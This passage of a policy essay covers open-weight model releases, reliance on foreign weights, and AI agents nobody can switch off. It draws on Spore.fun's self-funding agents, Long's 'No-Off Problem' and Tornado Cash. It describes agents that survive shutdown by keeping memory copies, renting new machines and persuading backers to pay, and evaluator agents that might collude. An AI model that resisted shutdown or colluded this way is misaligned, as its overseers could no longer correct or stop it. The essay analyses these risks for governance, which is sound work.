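Publication of the weights would be the last tier, as in the staged releases that Casper and colleagues recommend. If a model had new hacking abilities, its weights could be released once maintainers of important software had fixed the flaws it could find and most users had installed the fixes. A regulator could tie the release to the share of machines still vulnerable rather than to a date, so that slow repairs would delay it.

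In biology, the last tier might never open, because defences against a new disease take much longer to put in place. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that better safeguards and better-prepared societies could make open releases safer. On that view, a model too dangerous to publish in 2026 might be acceptable years later, but only if somebody builds the defences in the meantime.

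Neither tiers nor tests stop a developer in a country without them from publishing a comparable model while everyone else waits. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and that China would have to agree to it. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because a pandemic would harm China too.

The Wire China is more hopeful about agreements on open-weight models than about other AI agreements, because researchers anywhere can download a published model and check whether it meets an agreed standard. Neither China nor the United States would have to trust the other's inspectors, and it would be easy to expose a developer that had lied about its tests. But the check comes after the release, when a dangerous model is already on people's computers. To prevent the release, a country would have to let foreign testers see unpublished weights, or other countries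 would have to trust its test results. Governments could first agree on common tests, then use published models to check whether each side had run them honestly.

China and the United States share some interests. China's draft would ban exports of AI tools for attacking computer networks, and the United States suspended Fable 5 over fears that it could be used in much the same way. KSAT reports that the two governments were also making progress on a system to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. None of this commits either country to stopping a release, and each would still be tempted to call the other's models the dangerous ones.

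### Countries that rely on other people's weights

Most countries have no developer that can train a leading model, so many build on weights that foreign companies publish. The Japanese government's AI programme partly funded Rakuten's DeepSeek-based model and funded another based on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, also uses Qwen. Danish, Bulgarian and Polish projects have used models from the French company Mistral, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*.

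China's draft rules made these projects look less secure. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by the Center for a New American Security in October 2026, considers what the draft means for "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to control the AI it relies on. It describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for openness. In India, Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) warned of uncertainty for businesses that use DeepSeek and Qwen.

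Nobody can take away the weights these countries already have, but Sharma argues that the countries could lose access to the next release. If a ministry's model is four months behind the best closed models when new releases stop, and the ministry can't improve it much, the model will be 16 months behind a year later. It will still translate documents as well as before, but it may be a poor defence against attackers who use newer models.

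Sharma compares this with telecom equipment from China's Huawei. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks. Approved costs then grew to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished after six years. Replacing a model is much easier, since moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. But the change would be slower and more expensive for a ministry that has trained its engineers on one family of models and built all its software around it.

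Suppliers can use this dependence to influence other countries. China's Commerce Ministry has promised extra help with technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Countries outside it might one day get new models later than members, or not at all. The United States also has influence. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

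Restricting American open models wouldn't reduce this dependence and might increase the world's reliance on China's. Just Security argues that most governments and universities will build on open models because they can't afford to train their own or to rely entirely on expensive closed ones. If American companies stop publishing open models, these institutions will turn to Chinese developers. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns Europeans that adopting Chinese models uncritically would only replace one dependence with another.

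The Manhattan Institute proposes a regular schedule of American releases, which would give these countries a second supplier. They can also protect themselves by building on models from more than one country, as South-East Asian projects already do with American and Chinese models. Sharma regards this as a sensible hedge for as long as switching stays cheap. Ethiopia did something similar with its telephone network. After relying on one Chinese supplier, it split the next contract between two to recover some bargaining power. Both suppliers were Chinese, though, so this would have helped little if Beijing had stopped exports altogether.

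## Can AI agents that no one can switch off be governed?

A licence to publish weights, a compulsory safety test and a ban on hosting a Chinese model all work by telling somebody what to do. Hu and Rong argued in May 2026 that some AI agents leave a government with no one it can usefully instruct. Ordinary regulation assumes a known person, visible conduct, jurisdiction and the power to change the system, and with such agents all four assumptions can fail at once.

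All four assumptions could fail in a single case. Suppose someone known only by a cryptocurrency address launches an agent that sells fake medical advice. The agent runs in a sealed part of a chip, where nobody can see what it is doing. The machine is in another country, and if its government objects, the agent can rent another machine elsewhere, much as Bitcoin miners moved after China banned mining in 2021. When the police identify the woman who launched the agent, they find that she kept no way of stopping it.

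### Nobody to address, or nobody who can stop it

Hu and Rong call it an accountability gap when no identifiable person can be held responsible for a system. In an incapacitation gap, there is such a person, but they can't change or stop the system. A system can have either gap without the other.

| | Somebody can stop the system | Nobody can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone identifiable is responsible | A chatbot on its developer's servers | Tornado Cash, the cryptocurrency program |
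| Nobody identifiable is responsible | An anonymous customer's agent on a commercial cloud | Spore.fun's agents, as Hu and Rong describe them |

Hu and Rong consider either gap enough to defeat ordinary regulation, but that seems too strong for the accountability gap. A cloud company can stop the harm by shutting down an anonymous customer's agent, even if nobody identifies or punishes the customer. The incapacitation gap is more serious because the harm can continue after a court has convicted the right person.

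They also argue that punishment can't serve any of its four traditional purposes. Retribution needs somebody to blame, locking up a developer doesn't restrain the agent, and nobody can reform a program that nobody can edit. Deterrence fails too, they say, because the system keeps running whatever happens to its maker. But courts also punish people to deter others from doing the same thing. Laws against arson, for example, give people a reason not to start a forest fire, even though they can't call it back once it spreads.

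Arbel and others propose giving every agent a legal owner through an "Algorithmic Corporation", a company that people own and AI systems run, so that victims would have somebody to sue. Hu and Rong accept that this would help with the accountability gap, but object that the owners might be unable to stop the agents and would then pay for harm they couldn't prevent. This liability might at least make investors insist on an off switch before investing.

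### Spore.fun

The closest thing to a working example is Spore.fun, the population of self-funding agents on the Phala network. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) names Marvin Tong of Phala as its developer. An agent can produce two offspring once the maximum supply of its cryptocurrency token is worth about 500,000 dollars. Agents that attract too little money die out.

Hu and Rong say that no human is in charge of these agents. People have a larger role in *A hybrid marketplace of ideas*, because the parent agent's token holders vote on the characteristics and purpose of its offspring. The voters may be anonymous and live in many countries, but they make decisions, and they buy their tokens on markets that somebody runs.

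The claim that nobody can stop the agents also needs qualifying, because a machine's owner can unplug it even if a sealed chip prevents them from looking inside. To survive being unplugged, an agent needs a copy of its memory elsewhere, enough money to rent another machine, and an owner willing to rent it one. A government may still find it hard to stop the agent, because there could be many such owners and each can stop it only on their own machine.

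Little is known about how capable or numerous these agents are. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes them as acting through social media and blockchain markets, where they compete for attention and money. Hu and Rong do not report a count of the agents or a test of their abilities. If there were one founder and each agent had two offspring, the five reported generations would total 62 descendants. The real number could be lower, since many tokens presumably never reached the threshold, or higher if there were several founders.

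Money probably limits their abilities. At the cheap rental rate mentioned earlier, an agent that ran Kimi K3 continuously would need to earn about 46,000 dollars a month. An agent whose tokens were valued at 500,000 dollars could not raise that much by selling them, because the price would fall if it tried to sell a large share. An agent could use a much smaller model, or buy access to a large one from a commercial host, but the commercial host could cut it off. Hu and Rong describe the agents' models as open-weight, but the software they name, ElizaOS, is a harness that works with many models.

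Spore.fun therefore shows that people can build agents that pay for themselves and are hard to stop, but it is not evidence that such agents can yet do serious damage. Both limits could weaken as small models improve.

### The No-Off Problem

A jointly trained model could be much more capable than a Spore.fun agent. Alexander Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, considers what would happen if thousands of people trained a model together in return for shares in it. He has a commercial interest in this kind of training because he works at Pluralis Research, which develops it, but he calls the difficulty of stopping such a model its most significant long-term risk.

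The difficulty comes from how contributors would earn money. They would own the model and share the income from customers in proportion to the compute they had supplied. If anyone could copy the complete weights, a company could run the model more cheaply in its own data centre and their shares would be worth little. So the network would divide the weights among its members' machines and never let anyone assemble the whole set.

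Switching off a shared model requires enough owners to leave that the remaining machines can't hold it. Suppose a model needs the memory of 1,000 machines and 5,000 are taking part. If the network can move pieces of the model between machines as owners leave, more than 4,000 owners have to quit quickly, before others join. Each would give up an income. If customers kept paying the same total, the last 1,000 owners would each earn five times as much as before, which is a strong reason to stay. Long adds that a model able to influence people might itself persuade new owners to join.

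The one emergency measure he sees during training is for outsiders to join the run and deliberately spoil it. That would be expensive and would fail if the network could reliably check every contribution. After that, he thinks, governments might have to disrupt the physical communications network.

Long still expects joint training to reduce risk overall. The training data and methods would be public, so users could check what had gone into the model. Smaller companies and countries could own part of a leading model without having to build one. Since nobody would hold the complete weights, no individual could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, which anyone can do with an ordinary open-weight model.

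The last advantage is real, but it depends on the same feature that makes the model hard to stop. If somebody extracted the weights, the model would become an open-weight model like any other. Otherwise, its safety would depend on a majority of its owners, who profit from its use and might well vote against a correction that made it less useful.

No such system existed when Long wrote. He listed five things that joint training would need, such as letting machines join and leave freely and withstanding sabotage, and said that nobody had combined all five to train a model with more than 100 billion parameters. He argued that paying people to take part could bring in enormous resources. Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts of electricity on average in 2022, some 70 times what 350,000 H100 chips would draw. But mining machines can't train neural networks, and mining doesn't require them to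 exchange large amounts of data, as joint training does. The decentralised training runs described earlier used a tiny fraction of the compute of the largest company runs.

### How Tornado Cash worked

The best evidence about software that nobody can switch off comes from Tornado Cash, which is not an AI system. It runs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record of payments with identical copies on thousands of computers. The record shows which address paid which, so anyone who knows your address can look up everything you have spent from it.

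*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explains how Tornado Cash broke that link. A user paid a fixed sum, for example 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and kept a secret code. Later they used a new address to prove mathematically that they knew the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and the program paid out 1 ether. If 1,000 people had deposits in the pool, an observer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing whose money it was. The sums were fixed because an unusual amount would have linked a withdrawal to its deposit.

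In 2020 the developers gave up their ability to change these programs. From then on, nobody could alter or remove them without changing Ethereum itself.

People used Tornado Cash for lawful privacy and to hide stolen money. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the service, making it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said that criminals had laundered more than 7 billion dollars through it since 2019. According to Mondaq's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict*, the Treasury alleged that North Korea's Lazarus Group had used it to launder 600 million dollars from a single theft.

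### What the sanctions changed

The programs kept running, but people used them far less. Brownworth and colleagues compared weekly averages before and after the sanctions, up to December 2023. Deposits on Ethereum fell from 1,184 a week to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined fall of 72 per cent.

Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, report a steeper fall, of more than 90 per cent within a month, on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon. Their starting figure for Ethereum, an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions, looks too high, because they count only about 202,000 deposits there in total. At that rate, users would have made all of them in about a year, but the service had been running for more than two and a half years before the sanctions. The weekly average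 probably describes a busy period, so 72 per cent is a safer estimate for Ethereum.

The sanctions worked through the businesses and people around the code. Tornado Cash's main websites went offline, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked payments connected with it. Cristodaro and colleagues add that major wallets (the apps people use to hold cryptocurrency) disabled access or displayed warnings, and that some companies that pass transactions to the blockchain refused to handle those involving Tornado Cash. Well-known programmers also distanced themselves from the service. The service gives each user less privacy when fewer people use it, so each user who left gave the others another reason to leave.

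The two studies differ on how much this damaged the service. Brownworth and colleagues found that every pool except the largest held more money on average after the sanctions than before, and that deposits recovered during 2023. Cristodaro and colleagues found that the Ethereum pools lost more than two-thirds of their money within 18 months. Part of the difference may arise because one study uses an average as its baseline and the other uses a peak, and because the first finding excludes the largest pool, which held most of the money. But the studies also describe different trends in 2023, so it is unclear whether Tornado Cash still offered good privacy to those who stayed.

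Neither study shows how much money laundering the sanctions prevented. Cristodaro and colleagues could not observe whether criminals switched to other services, and there was no similar unsanctioned service to compare with. Lawful users also lost a privacy tool.

In August 2023, a court added to the pressure by ruling that the Treasury could sanction software. New payments on Ethereum take effect only when someone includes them in a block, a batch of transactions added to the record every 12 seconds. Specialist firms called builders assemble most blocks. Many had kept including Tornado Cash transactions after the sanctions, perhaps because they doubted that the Treasury had this power. After the ruling, builders responsible for 89 per cent of blocks stopped including them.

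If 11 per cent of blocks will accept a Tornado Cash transaction, it waits about nine blocks on average, or just under two minutes. If 99 per cent of blocks refused it, the wait would still be only about 20 minutes. To stop Tornado Cash at this stage, a government would have needed virtually every builder to cooperate. By late 2023 almost all the Tornado Cash transactions that the large builders processed went through one firm, Titan Builder. Brownworth and colleagues rightly take this as a sign that the service was fragile, but another builder could have taken Titan's place. They also found that blocks with these transactions earned lower fees than others, so the builders who accepted them probably acted on principle.

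### The developers in court

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of the developers, in August 2022. In May 2024 a court convicted him of laundering $2.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. The judges faulted him because the program put no obstacle in the way of criminals. He appealed that week, as CoinDesk's *Tornado Cash Developer Alexey Pertsev Appeals Guilty Verdict* (2024) reported. The Dutch court in effect punished him for building and releasing the program, even though he could no longer change it.

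American law moved the other way in late 2024, when a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning some of Tornado Cash's programs. The judges reasoned that nobody can own code that nobody can control, so it wasn't property the Treasury could block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. In Cristodaro and colleagues' data, use did not noticeably recover over the next three months, although they mention a limited rebound in their summary.

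American prosecutors still pursued another co-founder, Roman Storm. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison, but couldn't agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. His lawyers asked the judge to acquit him, citing the Supreme Court's ruling that the internet provider Cox wasn't liable merely for knowing about its customers' piracy. Prosecutors answered that Storm had maintained and updated the service and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers were using it. The judge heard both sides in April 2026, and prosecutors asked for an October retrial on the other two charges.

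A Justice Department official said that the department would no longer approve new prosecutions over truly decentralised programs that merely automate transactions between users. This policy protects programmers who write useful software and don't profit from crime. Applied to AI agents, though, it would perversely expose a developer who kept an off switch and went on maintaining an agent to more legal risk than one who removed the switch.

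### Would the same pressure work on an AI agent?

Hu and Rong treat Tornado Cash as an example of the incapacitation gap, and its code did keep running despite everything governments did to its makers. But governments can reduce harm without stopping a program, and they probably did so here.

An AI agent would be easier to stop than Tornado Cash by cutting off its money. Tornado Cash has no hosting bills, because Ethereum's computers store its code and users pay for each transaction. A large AI model can't run on a blockchain like this. It needs particular machines with powerful chips, and someone has to pay for them every month. Suppose an agent earned 3,000 dollars a month and spent 1,000 on compute. If pressure on exchanges and wallets cut its income by 72 per cent, it would earn 840 dollars a month, which wouldn't cover its compute costs, and it would eventually run out of money.

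In other ways, an agent would be harder to deal with. When Tornado Cash's websites went offline, the program did nothing to restore access, and people had to find other ways to reach it. A capable agent could look for a new host, open accounts under other names or persuade supporters to pay its bills. It could also save money when it had more than it needed.

Tornado Cash did what its developers had written it to do. Governments disliked how people used it, which is an example of what Bostrom calls the political problem. An AI agent, however, may do something its launcher never wanted, and in an incapacitation gap even a launcher who is eager to help can't correct it. Cutting off the agent's income might take months, which is acceptable if it is posting spam but not if it is hacking hospitals.

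### Rules built into the infrastructure

Since orders may not reach these agents, Hu and Rong propose building rules into the systems the agents depend on. They compare this to a barrier down the middle of a road, which makes it nearly impossible to cross into the oncoming lanes, whether or not the driver knows the law. A speed limit, by contrast, relies on telling drivers what to do and punishing those who disobey.

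Their examples are two draft standards for Ethereum, ERC-8004 and ERC-8183. (An ERC, or Ethereum Request for Comments, is a proposal that programmers may adopt.) Under ERC-8004, a company that wants to hire an agent to translate a manual for 50 dollars could look the agent up in three shared registries, which cover its identity, its reputation, and the results of checks on its work. A checker can confirm some results without seeing inside the sealed chip.

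ERC-8183 covers the payment. The company pays the 50 dollars into a program that holds it, and the agent delivers the translation. The program releases the money only after an evaluator confirms that the work meets the terms. An optional rule could block the job at the start if the agent's reputation was too low, but nobody would have to know who launched the agent.

Hu and Rong present ERC-8004 as a response to the accountability gap and ERC-8183 as a response to the incapacitation gap. Both would be useful in an honest market, but each only partly fills its gap. A registry entry identifies an agent, not a person who can compensate its victims. An agent with a bad reputation might also register again under a new name. Customers could guard against this by refusing to deal with new agents, but that would exclude honest ones too.

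Withholding payment doesn't switch an agent off either. It puts pressure on agents that need the money, much as the sanctions did, but not on those with savings or another source of income. The evaluator only confirms that the agent did the job, so an agent can still be paid for harmful work. For example, a fraudster who hired an agent to write letters that imitate a bank's would approve them if they were convincing. If the evaluator is another AI agent, the two may also collude, as the pricing programs at German petrol stations apparently did.

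The standards apply only to agents that use them. In May 2026 both were still drafts under review, and Hu and Rong acknowledged that neither was mature or widely used. An agent could trade on a blockchain without following the standards, and customers might still use it if it charged less.

Hu and Rong think this is easier to deal with than anonymous agents, because relatively few people build the infrastructure, including the makers of sealed chips, the programmers who maintain the main blockchains and the bodies that certify hardware. The Tornado Cash figures partly support this view. Use fell almost as steeply on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which have weaker ties to the United States, as it did on Ethereum, perhaps because the same wallets serve all three. But one block builder was enough to keep transactions moving, which shows how little cooperation a determined user needs.

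### Who would write the rules?

If infrastructure determines what agents can do, the people who design it have a great deal of power. Fire exits are required by a building code that a legislature authorised, and voters can replace the legislators, but nobody elected the programmers who maintain Ethereum or the companies that make sealed chips. Hu and Rong regard this as the central problem with their proposal. They ask that rules built into infrastructure have a legitimate source of authority, that people be able to understand, challenge and revise them, and that no group be able to use them to dominate others.

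Cryptocurrency projects are usually governed by token-holder votes, but this gives the most votes to whoever has the most tokens, and few people take part. People who are affected by an agent but own no tokens cannot vote. Token-holder voting is also vulnerable to attack. In May 2023, according to Brownworth and colleagues, an attacker gained full control of Tornado Cash's token-holder votes, and later chose to give up that control after taking a fairly small number of tokens.

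Requiring that people can revise the rules also conflicts with the appeal of built-in rules. If nobody can change a rule, a briber or a dictator can't change it either, but its mistakes are permanent. A committee with the power to change it could correct mistakes, but a government could put pressure on the committee. Hu and Rong suggest compromises such as rules that expire unless people renew them.

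Governments can set the rules themselves instead of leaving them to programmers. Chip makers, exchanges and many compute markets have offices and bank accounts, so a law could require them to serve only agents that a named person can stop. Such a law would heavily burden people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as dissidents, and a repressive government could misuse the off switch. It would also miss agents on private machines. But it would apply while someone still controlled the agent and could be required to keep that control. Tornado Cash's developers could change its programs until 2020, so before then they could have complied with a court order to add safeguards.
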